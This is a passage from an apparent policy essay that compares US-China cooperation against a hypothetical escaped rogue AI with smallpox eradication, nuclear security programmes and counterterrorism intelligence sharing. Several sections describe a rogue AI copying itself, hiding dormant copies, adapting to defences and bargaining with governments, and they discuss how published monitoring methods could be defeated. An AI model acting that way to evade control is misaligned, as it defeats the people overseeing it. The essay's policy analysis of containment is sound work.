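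The virus also made cooperation easier. It infected only people, so no animals could reintroduce it. It produced a distinctive rash, and people without symptoms didn't pass it on. It could not learn what the vaccination teams were doing or bargain with either government to be left alone.

### The Soviet smallpox weapon

The Soviet Union made vaccine for the campaign while its military laboratories grew smallpox virus for use in war. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, and then expanded its weapons programme.

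Ken Alibek had been second in command of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency that did much of the Soviet Union's work on biological weapons. He moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in *Biohazard* (1999). According to Alibek, the military kept a stock of about 20 tonnes of smallpox at Zagorsk, near Moscow. The strain had come from India, where Soviet doctors were helping to fight the disease. Other specialists doubt some of Alibek's figures, and Russia has not opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors. But President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

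The two efforts even shared a leader, Viktor Zhdanov. Igor Domaradskij, who was deputy chairman of a secret council that guided the new weapons research in the 1970s, identified Zhdanov as its chairman.

The Soviet Union, which had proposed eradicating smallpox, also hid an outbreak from the WHO. In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three of them died. Officials sealed off the city and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but did not report the cases. The story reached the outside world about thirty years later, when a former Soviet deputy health minister, Pyotr Burgasov, said that a weapons test on a nearby island had infected someone on a passing ship. Others have suggested that that person caught the disease ashore.

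Although the exchange of vaccine gave neither side a military advantage, the end of smallpox could have given the Soviet Union one, because it made the Soviet weapon more valuable. Once countries stopped vaccinating, each new generation grew up without protection. A government that kept the virus and enough vaccine for its own people would have had a weapon against which few others had any defence.

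In the worked example of two states facing a rogue AI, a state that hoped to capture the AI had a reason to hold back from fighting it. Soviet leaders could fight smallpox and still keep the virus, because they could help remove it from villages in India while storing it in freezers at home. Smallpox did stop killing people, which is encouraging in one respect, because it suggests that a partner that wants to own a threat may still help end the immediate danger.

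But this cooperation took place before the West discovered the Soviet stockpile. Western governments had no inside account of the modern Soviet programme until a Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, nine years after the WHO declared smallpox eradicated. If the Americans had learned of the stockpile in 1975, Congress might well have refused to pay for a campaign that would leave Americans unvaccinated. The WHO's commissions could not have found it, because they looked for the disease among the population, and the WHO relied on governments to declare their laboratory stocks.

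A government could cheat in the same way during a joint shutdown of a rogue AI. It could delete every copy it found except one, and keep that one on a disconnected machine to study or turn into a weapon. Hiding a file would be much easier than hiding 20 tonnes of virus. If a rival suspected this, it would have reason to keep a copy too.

Stored copies can also escape. In 1978, less than a year after the last natural case, smallpox escaped from a research laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer. Suppose, for illustration, that two governments each keep a copy of a rogue AI, and each copy has a 5% chance of escaping each year. The chance that at least one escapes within ten years would be about 64%. A joint agreement to destroy an AI would therefore have to cover what happens to the last copies. Countries have never fully settled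 this for smallpox, and laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus.

### Comparing smallpox with a rogue AI

The smallpox campaign had time to make mistakes. Nineteen years passed between Zhdanov's speech and the last natural case, and the superpowers largely failed to cooperate for the first seven. A great many people died because of the delay, but it didn't make the disease harder to eradicate. Several countries eliminated smallpox in those years, and the vaccine improved. A rogue AI, however, could become harder to stop every day. If, hypothetically, its copies doubled daily, a government that spent a week arguing would have 128 times as many to find. At that rate, a debate as long as the one over the 1966 smallpox budget would take too long even if it led to the right decision.

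The superpowers also agreed about what they were fighting. Neither suspected the other of causing the outbreaks in India, and a villager could recognise the disease from a picture on a card. Even so, WHO staff at first thought governments were reporting about 5% of cases, then found the figure was closer to 1%. A rogue AI might try to hide from investigators, and each government might think the other had released it.

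Smallpox had a proven remedy. When Zhdanov spoke, vaccination was more than 150 years old and had already ended the disease in the Soviet Union, the United States and most of Europe. Nobody has had to remove an escaped AI from even one large country. Governments know how to disconnect a data centre, but not whether that would be enough or how to confirm that no copies remained.

The malaria campaign is probably a better comparison than smallpox for an enemy that adapts. It had American support, a long head start and much more money than the smallpox campaign. In *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, Henderson recalls that it took at least a fifth of the WHO's funds in the 1960s and had 500 to 600 international specialists. It failed partly because mosquitoes evolved resistance to DDT, the insecticide the campaign depended on, and more spraying produced more resistance. Mosquitoes took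 years and many generations to adapt, without understanding what people were doing. A capable AI might change its methods within hours of seeing a defence work, or try to bargain with one of the governments.

An AI could also hide in places comparable to the animals that shelter some diseases. A copy might run on a privately owned computer in a third country, or sit on a storage drive for years without running. Tuberculosis bacteria can similarly stay dormant in a person for decades, which *Lessons and Benefits* gives as one reason tuberculosis is a poor candidate for eradication.

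Some of the campaign's methods would still be useful. Ring vaccination showed that a small team with good information could do more than a huge effort aimed at everyone. For AI, the equivalent would be finding infected machines quickly, isolating them, and protecting the systems connected to them, which would cost far less than shutting down whole countries. But this depends on detecting most infections early, and an AI spreading over the internet would not stay near the last machine it infected, whereas smallpox usually spread to people near the last victim.

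The United States and China could also divide the work according to what each has most of, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against smallpox with American staff and Soviet vaccine. The United States has most of the computing power that would need to be searched, while Chinese engineers know the Chinese open-weight models that an escaped system might copy or use. Neither government would have to match the other's contribution, as long as each could see that the other's was real.

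Certification might be the most useful part to copy. After a shutdown, every country would want to reconnect its networks, but each would worry that another had missed a copy of the AI. Independent inspectors could visit data centres and examine records, much as the smallpox commissions checked Indonesia. But they could not wait two years before certifying a country, and neither government would easily let foreigners move freely through the buildings where it trains its best AI. Inspectors would find it even harder to get access to military computers, which is where a government that wanted to keep a copy would probably put it.

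## Helping a rival secure dangerous technology: nuclear materials and AI safety methods

Advising a rival on how to keep a bomb or an AI under control is riskier than exchanging smallpox vaccine, which taught neither superpower anything about the other's weapons. The advice may make the rival's technology more useful or reveal something about one's own. Governments have sometimes given such advice anyway, out of self-interest. If terrorists steal a rival's uranium, or one of the rival's officers fires a missile without orders, the victims may well live in another country.

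Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's accident would do a country 500 units of harm, and that the country's advice would cut the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%. Giving the advice would then prevent 15 units of expected harm. The country should help if strengthening the rival and giving away secrets would each do it 5 units of harm, but not if each would do 10. Nobody can measure these harms, and officials who distrust a rival tend to estimate them high.

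### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some on aircraft and missiles that allied forces operated. Documents published by the National Security Archive at George Washington University show that American officials worried about an ally seizing a weapon or a deranged person trying to fire one. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for these weapons. These are locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, which the troops guarding it do not have.

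A Soviet weapon fired without orders would have been just as dangerous to Americans, so Washington wanted Moscow to have locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs", which is probably too strong. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose 2024 study they cite, found that the Americans explained only that such locks existed and what they were for, and left Soviet engineers to build their own. They could do this because the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. The Soviet Union did later fit coded locks, though it is hard to know how much the American example influenced that.

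The locks also made American weapons easier to deploy. Kennedy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to the European allies because he worried that the weapons were not secure, and he let the shipments resume once there were plans to fit locks. A Soviet general could reasonably have concluded that the locks had put more American warheads within range of Moscow. A government that helps a rival with locks takes the same risk, since the rival may then feel safe keeping more weapons ready to fire.

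Later locks were harder to share because engineers built them deep into the weapon, so a full explanation would have revealed part of its design. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), who directed the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recounts that Chinese specialists asked for help in 1982. They gave the request to Harold Agnew, an earlier director of the laboratory, when he visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. The US energy department, which owns the weapons laboratories, refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

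That reading of the treaty is open to question. The treaty forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and helping countries without such weapons to acquire them, but China had been a nuclear power since 1964. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues believed that Russia might have given China that help instead.

### Paying to secure the Soviet arsenal

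When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, 3,429 of its strategic warheads were in newly independent Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to the National Security Archive (2016). Soviet nuclear sites had relied more on closed borders and fear of the secret police than on good fences and accurate inventories, but after the breakup the borders were open and the guards were often unpaid.

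An attempt that autumn to take $1 billion from the American defence budget for Soviet aid had failed, since few members of Congress wanted to send money to an old enemy during a recession. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, won support for a narrower plan. It let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December. The Pentagon spent roughly $8 billion over two decades on what became the Nunn–Lugar programme, and the energy and state departments spent billions more. Much of the money went to American contractors, who supplied services and equipment such as cranes, cutting tools and safer railway wagons. Russians complained about this arrangement, but it made the programme easier to defend in Congress.

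The figures in the table come from DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013). DTRA is the Pentagon agency that ran much of the work.

| | Former Soviet total, about 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Goal for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |

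Most of this happened early. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) counted 6,760 deactivated warheads by August 2005, nearly nine-tenths of the final figure. "Deactivated" means only that workers took the warheads off their missiles. Russia did not let Americans watch it dismantle the warheads themselves. Russia would have retired some of these weapons anyway, because they were old or arms treaties required it. The clearest success was outside Russia. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia, so none of the three became a new nuclear power.

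The programme's best-known operation also took place outside Russia. The Ulba metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan had about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium left over from an abandoned Soviet submarine project, enough for some two dozen bombs. Kazakhstan's new government did not want the uranium and told the American embassy about it. In October 1994 a team of 31 Americans flew in secretly for an operation called Project Sapphire. They spent about six weeks packing the uranium into 448 drums, which three military transport planes carried to the United States. Kazakhstan received roughly $25 million in money and goods. Washington had told Moscow beforehand, and Moscow did not object.

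Project Sapphire shows how quickly governments can secure dangerous material when its owner wants to give it up. But Kazakhstan was a new and friendly state, not a rival of the United States. The United States never persuaded Russia to give up uranium on those terms. Russia did sell 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled warheads, diluted into reactor fuel, but that was a commercial deal that earned it billions of dollars over twenty years.

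Inside Russia, scientists often made more progress than officials. Hecker first visited the two main Russian weapons laboratories in 1992. Staff there had gone months without pay, and American officials feared that some might sell their knowledge abroad. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of the laboratory at Snezhinsk, killed himself after failing to find money for wages. American and Russian laboratories began joint research in basic physics, where they shared interests and had few secrets to protect. They then worked on protecting nuclear material, with radiation detectors at the gates, better seals and computerised records of what each building held. American money also helped former weapons scientists find peaceful work.

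### Why Russia accepted help, and why it stopped

Access was a constant problem. Eighteen years after the programme began, analysts were still debating how willing Russia was to open its weapons facilities (Congressional Research Service, 2009). The United States spent more than $300 million on a fortified plutonium store at Mayak, in the Urals. Builders finished it in 2003, but the two governments could not agree on how Americans would check what Russia put inside. The Pentagon also spent nearly $100 million on a plant near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, to dispose of missile fuel, then learned that Russia had already used the fuel to launch satellites.

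Congress had also made the money conditional on the president certifying each year that Russia was committed to goals such as complying with arms control agreements. In 2002 the administration of George W. Bush refused to certify this because it doubted that Russia had given up its chemical and biological weapons. New projects stalled until Congress let the president waive the requirement. Some critics opposed the aid altogether, arguing that every dollar the United States spent on dismantling old Russian missiles freed a dollar for Russia to spend on new ones. Russian security officials, in turn, were suspicious of Americans who wanted to visit secret cities.

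In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not extend the programme's underlying agreement. The terms, set in 1992, protected the Americans from almost all liability, and Russia, by then richer, was no longer willing to accept them. The agreement expired in June 2013. *The Sun Sets on Nunn-Lugar in Russia* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2013) reported that a narrower agreement replaced it, ending some joint work and letting other work continue. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. The Arms Control Association observed that year that Congress had become less willing to send money to Russia, and that it was unclear whether Russia would maintain the security equipment Americans had paid for. In December 2014, Russian officials told the Americans that from 2015 they would accept no more help guarding most of their nuclear sites.

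Terrorist theft of Russian uranium was still a danger in 2015. The programme mattered less by then, partly because Russia was better able to deal with the danger alone. But the two governments gave up even the exchanges that cost little and that specialists on both sides wanted to keep. In the 1990s Russia had been too poor to refuse help and too weak for Americans to worry much about strengthening a rival. Once Russia recovered, a shared interest in guarding uranium was not enough to keep the cooperation going.

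Poverty gave Russia a reason to accept help securing its nuclear materials. The United States and China are unlikely to be in that position when an AI escapes, since both have money and skilled engineers, and both have a great deal to hide. If either accepts help, the reason will probably be fear, or embarrassment over an accident it cannot handle alone.

### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

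China is a better test of cooperation with a rising partner. Its nuclear scientists began visiting Los Alamos in 1978, shortly before the two countries established full diplomatic relations, and they let Americans see a surprising amount in return. In June 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and several weapons institutes. According to Hecker, two were full-time weapons scientists and the other three worked on foreign intelligence, which their hosts knew. When senior Chinese officials asked in 1994 to see the Nevada test site in exchange, the energy department refused.

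In October 1994, Hecker led a Los Alamos delegation to China's main weapons laboratory, at Mianyang in Sichuan, to find out whether Chinese nuclear material was as poorly guarded as Russia's. The Americans also worried about safety, because they had concluded that Chinese weapons were probably not "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that set off the explosives at a single point could cause a nuclear blast. Their hosts told them that China needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety before it joined a test ban, and China carried out one of those tests that week without telling the visitors.

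The tests show that safety can be hard to separate from military strength. Hui Zhang, a researcher at Harvard, concludes in a 2025 history that the October test demonstrated the principles of a more advanced warhead, which later made it possible to put several warheads on one missile. A test in July 1996 showed that China could use explosives that are much less likely to go off by accident. Chinese designers were making their warheads safer, lighter and smaller in the same series of tests, so an American who had advised them on safety could not have been sure of improving only safety.

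The US government approved a programme of laboratory exchanges in 1994 but limited it to safeguarding nuclear material and preventing the spread of weapons. Officials from six agencies supervised every contact. Its high point was a week in June 1998, when American and Chinese scientists demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing. Hecker had hoped this would build enough trust to move on to the safety of the weapons themselves.

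The exchanges ended less than a year later. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China held secret details of American warheads, including the W88, which American submarines carry. A US House committee led by Christopher Cox, which was mainly investigating the transfer of missile technology, also looked into this. Its report concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons. In March 1999 the New York Times reported that the theft had taken place at Los Alamos. The government dismissed a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee, and held him in solitary confinement for months. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

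A panel led by a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, also reviewed the evidence on behalf of the intelligence agencies. It agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying and that they had probably sped up its work. But it thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended assessing the laboratory contacts, which might have value for safety. Hecker says that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. He is not neutral, because he ran the laboratory and championed the exchanges, but the Jeremiah panel had no such stake and did not want to end the contacts either.

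China broke off contact with the American laboratories, and later attempts to restart the exchanges stalled over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted it to state that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency under George W. Bush, could persuade his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The Cox Report had also led many Chinese people to believe that their country's most honoured scientists had copied their work from the Americans, which humiliated Qian and his colleagues. China's weapons scientists kept working with Russia's, and a letter from 2020 shows that they were still doing so.

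Civilian cooperation lasted longer. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, Americans helped improve security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material, and in 2016 the two governments opened a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Rivalry has since derailed official contact even there, according to NTI (2026), a Washington organisation that Nunn co-founded. Experts from both countries still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

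Hecker thinks Chinese scientists cared less about particular American secrets than about how American laboratories chose problems, trained people and checked computer models against experiments. He still believes cooperation was right, because it made Chinese nuclear material safer and gave Americans a view of a very secretive programme. A sceptic could argue from the same history that if a rival mainly wants to learn how good laboratories work, it will gain a lot from joint safety projects even if classified documents stay secret.

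### Which AI safety work could rivals share?

Chinese and American researchers already share a good deal. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of these papers have no foreign authors. They mainly ask what governments could safely add to this. They consider verification and protocols safer to share than infrastructure and evaluation, for the reasons shown in the table.

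| Area | What rivals would work on | Main worries |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model | A hidden flaw that lets one side cheat; inspectors who learn about a data centre's security |
| Protocols | Common definitions and procedures, such as what to report after an incident | Governments that write the rules to suit their own companies |
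| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | Use of the same machines to build stronger AI; sabotage |
| Evaluation | Tests of what a model can do and whether it is safe | Methods that draw more ability out of a model; secrets about weapons or hacking |

Verification is relatively safe because it usually confirms something one side has already stated, so neither learns much new. AI inspectors could also work within limits that governments set in advance, like those on the cameras of Open Skies aircraft. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden flaws by developing the verification tools in public and paying people who find weaknesses. Protocols are safer still, since they consist mostly of what both sides already know.

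Testing models together is riskier, even though a test does not change the model. To learn the most a model can do, researchers have to find ways to get its best performance. One such method, asking language models to think step by step, improved their results on many tasks, and developers then built it into their products. Joint tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking could also force each government to reveal what it knows about those abilities.

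The ranking rests on argument, because rivals have done too little of this work for anyone to measure the results. It also covers only the risks, since Bucknall and colleagues chose not to assess the benefits of each kind of cooperation. Protocols might be the safest thing to share partly because they change so little. An agreed reporting form, for example, would not find any copies of an escaped AI. The case that verification would help is stronger, because two governments that had promised to shut down infected data centres would each want proof that the other had done it.

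Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for areas of agreement that could support shared protocols. They compared 44 American and Chinese documents, including laws, government policies and company papers, and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. Agreement was strong on the need for AI to be reliable and transparent to users. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and President Trump has since cancelled the most important American one, Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The two governments could also mean quite different things when they call for reliable AI.

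### Publishing alignment and control research

In September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, proposed going further than shared protocols. It wants the American and Chinese governments to declare alignment and control research a public good and commit to publishing the latest work. Alignment research tries to keep an AI from having misaligned goals, and control research tries to limit the harm it can do if it has them. The think tank reasons that a country gains no lasting advantage by keeping such methods secret, because secrecy makes it more likely that somebody else will build an AI nobody can control. It thinks publishing might make sense for the United States even if China did not do the same. Chinese companies could build the methods into the open-weight models that people download worldwide, which would make those models less likely to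 cause trouble in America.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It compares the problem to permissive action links and warns that making Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable. It suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical matters and discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting instead.

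A well-known example of this worry is a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward the kind they prefer. Researchers worked on this method partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also turned awkward text generators into chatbots that companies could sell. An AI that reliably does what it is told is safer but also more useful to an army.

Safer AI might lead to more accidents. Suppose a rival runs 10 powerful AI agents, and each has a 2% chance of escaping in a given year. The chance that at least one escapes is about 18%. Better safety methods that halve the risk for each agent cut this to about 10%. But if the rival is so reassured that it runs 30 agents, the chance rises to 26%, and the rival has three times as many agents working for it. The help reduces the chance of an escape only if the rival runs fewer than about 20 agents.

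The case for sharing safety methods therefore depends largely on whether fear of losing control is slowing the rival down. If Chinese companies would deploy their systems at the same speed anyway, better safety methods reduce the danger with little disadvantage to the United States. If fear is slowing them down, sharing the methods could lead them to deploy faster. Eric Xu has suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. That is only one executive's opinion, but going by it, worry does not seem to have slowed the industry much. On that evidence, the case for publishing is fairly good. It is stronger for methods that mainly reveal when something has gone wrong than for methods that mainly make a model more obedient, because detecting problems adds less to what a model can do.

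Publishing a safety method makes it available to people who want to defeat it and to AI models, which learn from published text. Developers could reasonably publish the principles and withhold the details of how they monitor their own systems. Researchers also learn less from reading a paper than from working side by side. That difference mattered in 1994, when China's weapons laboratories were far behind, but it matters less for AI safety because Chinese AI researchers are good enough to use most of what they read.

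Open publication would also be easier to defend at home than private exchanges, because nobody can steal research that is already public. The Center for American Progress limits its proposal to alignment and control, and says American companies have every right to guard their other technology from China. A joint laboratory would be harder to defend. *Containment Breach*, a recent congressional report that accuses the energy department of letting research partnerships strengthen China's military, reminds Hecker of the Cox Report. In September 2026, when the two governments agreed to talk about AI risks, American agencies were already accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. If American and Chinese engineers had been working together on safety at the time, some members of Congress would surely have asked whether the Chinese companies had learned to copy American models that way.

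## Sharing intelligence on third parties: counterterrorism after 2001

In early August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the Soviet Union had detected a nuclear test site in South Africa. He asked for "energetic efforts" to keep another country from getting the bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). A Soviet satellite had found the site in the Kalahari Desert about a week earlier, and History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* adds that workers had drilled two shafts there, each 750 feet deep. Neither superpower wanted South Africa to have nuclear weapons, and a tip about the test site gave away much less than advice on how to secure a warhead would have.

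On 10 August Warren Christopher, the acting secretary of state, sent the White House a draft reply to Brezhnev, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977). He wrote that the United States had no evidence of a planned test, and asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout so that Americans could check Brezhnev's claim themselves. He also complained that Moscow had issued a press statement at the same time, which made the tip look partly like propaganda.

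American satellites checked the Soviet report within days. By 13 August Philip Farley, a State Department official, was advising that the site was probably for nuclear tests and that waiting for proof might let one go ahead (*The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, 1977). Two days later Carter told Brezhnev that the satellites had confirmed the report. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany then put pressure on South Africa. The Soviet Union, which had no relations with South Africa, did not take part. On 23 August Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test. But South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s (Richelson, *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*). American analysts had predicted in 1977 that pressure could only delay this.

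### What governments pass on and what they hold back

The tip gave away something about Soviet capabilities, even though Brezhnev had not named a source. An American intelligence official concluded that Soviet satellites must now carry better cameras, and believed the Zeiss works in East Germany had made them, according to *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, the New Zealand news agency NZPA's summary of a New York Times story.

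Intelligence services therefore prefer to share conclusions but not the evidence. They write a shorter version of a secret report that leaves out anything pointing to the source, and the receiver usually promises not to share it further without permission. Allies are given more detail. The U.S. State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977) shows that when Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the French foreign minister about the Kalahari site, he sent the sensitive details through a separate channel.

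Leaving details out of a warning protects the source but makes the warning harder to use. Suppose the CIA has tapped a phone that three militants share. If it gives their names to Russia, Russian police can arrest them, but other militants will wonder how the police knew, and Russian spies will learn something about which phones the CIA can tap. If the CIA says only that militants plan to attack a concert, the source is safe, but Russian officials have little to act on.

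Rivals also have little reason to believe the intelligence they receive from each other. The sender chooses what to reveal, and might want to send the receiver's police after the wrong people, embarrass its government or watch how its services react. Allies learn to trust each other over years of accurate tips, but rivals exchange too few to build up a record.

A government that shares intelligence may want something in return, usually intelligence of the same kind. Governments have also asked for political favours, and after 2001 these favours shaped cooperation more than the intelligence did.

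### Russia after 11 September 2001

Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone the White House after al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington. He told Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that Russia was calling off its military exercises, which nervous American commanders might have misread.

On 24 September Putin said on television that Russia would share intelligence on terrorists and their training camps, open its airspace to humanitarian flights, and send more weapons to the Northern Alliance, the Afghan forces fighting the Taliban government that sheltered al-Qaeda. He also accepted that Central Asian governments might let the United States use their airfields. Ten days earlier his defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had ruled out even a hypothetical NATO presence there. By the end of the year, Americans were operating from Karshi-Khanabad in Uzbekistan and Manas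 in Kyrgyzstan, both former Soviet republics.

This was a real concession, but Putin also gained a lot from it. Russia had been arming the Northern Alliance against the Taliban for years. The Taliban had recognised Chechnya, a region of southern Russia where the Russian army was fighting separatists, as an independent state. The United States was now bombing one of Russia's enemies at its own expense.

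Putin also wanted the West to see Chechnya as part of the same war, and said so in the speech. The United States softened its criticism of Russian conduct there, and in February 2003 the State Department listed three Chechen groups as terrorist organisations. But the two governments never agreed on who the terrorists were. Washington distinguished fighters who took hostages from politicians who wanted independence, and in 2004 it gave asylum to Ilyas Akhmadov, the separatists' former foreign minister, whom Moscow considered a terrorist. That September, gunmen seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and more than 330 people died. Afterwards Putin asked a group of foreign visitors why Western leaders didn't invite Osama bin Laden to the White House for talks.

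Other quarrels had little to do with terrorism. In December 2001 the United States announced that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defences. In 2003 it invaded Iraq over Russian objections, and a year later NATO admitted Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The Central Asian bases began to look permanent. In July 2005 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group led by Russia and China, asked the United States to set a date for leaving them. Uzbekistan, angry at American criticism of a massacre of protesters, expelled the Americans that month. Kyrgyzstan announced in 2009 that it would close the Manas base, just as Russia was promising it about $2 billion in loans and aid. It then let the Americans stay for a higher rent, and they left in 2014.

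The decline was uneven. In 2009, a year after its war with Georgia, Russia agreed to let American troops and weapons cross its territory on the way to Afghanistan, because it did not want the Taliban back in power. It closed the route to military supplies in 2015, when the two countries were at odds over Ukraine. Russia cooperated longest where it shared a particular enemy with the United States, while promises to fight terrorism in general had much less effect.

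### China and the East Turkestan Islamic Movement

China's leader, Jiang Zemin, offered President George W. Bush help on 12 September 2001. On 28 September China voted with the rest of the UN Security Council for Resolution 1373, which obliges every state to freeze terrorists' money and deny them shelter. The Council agreed on this within 17 days of the attacks, partly because the resolution did not define terrorism, which let each government promise to fight terrorists while deciding for itself who they were.

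*U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation* (Kan 2010), a report for the US Congress, describes the help that followed as limited. Chinese specialists came to Washington within two weeks of the attacks, but the talks covered intelligence, not military action. China let the FBI open an office at the American embassy in Beijing, which the United States had long wanted. In December 2002 James Kelly, a senior State Department official, called the exchange of information unprecedented but added that the United States was "making judgments independently". Five years later, a visiting FBI official was still asking Beijing for more information.

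Bush told Congress in January 2002 that a common danger was "erasing old rivalries". About a week later, CIA director George Tenet testified that the September 11 attacks had not changed the fundamentals of China's approach to the United States. Tenet's assessment held up better, since China stopped criticising the United States by name in its official defence papers in 2002 but resumed in 2004.

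China mainly wanted support against separatists among the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in its north-western region of Xinjiang. On 26 August 2002 Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, announced in Beijing that the United States had designated a little-known Uyghur group, the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, as a terrorist organisation. The day before, according to the Southeast Missourian, China had published rules on missile exports that Washington had long demanded. The Congressional Research Service noted that critics suspected the Bush administration also wanted China's support on Iraq in the UN Security Council. American officials insisted they had relied on their own evidence about the group.

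The United States and China then jointly asked the United Nations to list the group too. Human Rights Watch (2002) thought China's greatest success since the attacks had been to soften American criticism of its policies, and noted that Jiang and Putin had promised to support each other against Muslim separatists in Xinjiang and Chechnya. The United States also stretched the label of terrorism when it presented the invasion of Iraq as part of the war on terrorism, although Iraq's government had no part in the 2001 attacks.

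Washington limited its cooperation with China. It reportedly let Chinese interrogators question the 22 Uyghurs it held at its Guantanamo Bay prison, but it refused to send them to China. American diplomats spent years looking for other countries to take them, and Kan reports that Albania, Bermuda, Palau and Switzerland had accepted 17 by early 2010.

The United States continued to support the Chinese view after the emergency had passed. In December 2014, when it wanted Chinese help against the Islamic State, its senior diplomat for East Asia said that China faced a threat from organisations like the East Turkestan Islamic Movement. Responsible Statecraft (2020), an American magazine that favours military restraint, says the United States was using the group as a bargaining chip.

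In November 2020 the United States announced that it had removed the group from its Terrorist Exclusion List, which immigration officials use. It said there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed, a period that includes the 2014 statement. By then China had detained more than a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps, and defended this as counterterrorism. Radio Free Asia's *US Drops ETIM From Terror List, Weakening China’s Pretext For Xinjiang Crackdown* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of whitewashing terrorists. But the U.S. State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020* says the group stayed on another American list because the United States was still bound by the UN listing, which it had itself requested.

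It is hard to tell how much the exchanges of intelligence achieved, because both governments kept them secret. The political damage is easier to see, since the United States gave credibility to an accusation that China kept using after the US government had stopped believing it.

### Warnings about particular attacks

In March 2011 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, wrote to the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, an ethnic Chechen living near Boston. It described him as a radical who meant to travel abroad and join underground groups. FBI agents interviewed him and his parents, found no link to terrorism and closed the case that June. They had also asked the FSB for more information, but the Russians largely ignored them, according to The Washington Times (2014). In September the FSB sent nearly the same message to the CIA, and American officials then put Tsarnaev on a watchlist (Inspectors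 General for the Intelligence Community, CIA, Department of Justice and Department of Homeland Security, 2014).

On 15 April 2013 Tsarnaev and his younger brother set off two bombs at the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 200. Russia shared details from its wiretaps only after the attack. WBUR (2014), a Boston radio station, doubts that these details would have been enough for the Americans to stop him. The tip had been about a danger to Russia, so American agents had no particular reason to connect it with Boston. If the FSB had answered their questions, they might at least have investigated him more thoroughly.

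The clearest success came in December 2017, when relations were poor because of Russian interference in the 2016 American election. The CIA told Russia about a planned attack in St Petersburg, and Russian police arrested the suspects before it happened. Putin telephoned President Trump to thank him, and the White House called the case an example of the good that could come from working together. Putin also promised to warn the United States of any threats against it, according to News On 6 (2017). Two years later, Putin thanked Trump again after another American tip led to arrests in the same city.

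When American agencies learn that someone intends to kill or seriously harm a person, they have a standing duty to warn the intended victim, even if that person is a foreigner. A 2015 directive sets out the rules and allows exceptions where a warning would endanger sources. Officials therefore do not have to decide each time whether the receiving government deserves help, or ask for anything in return.

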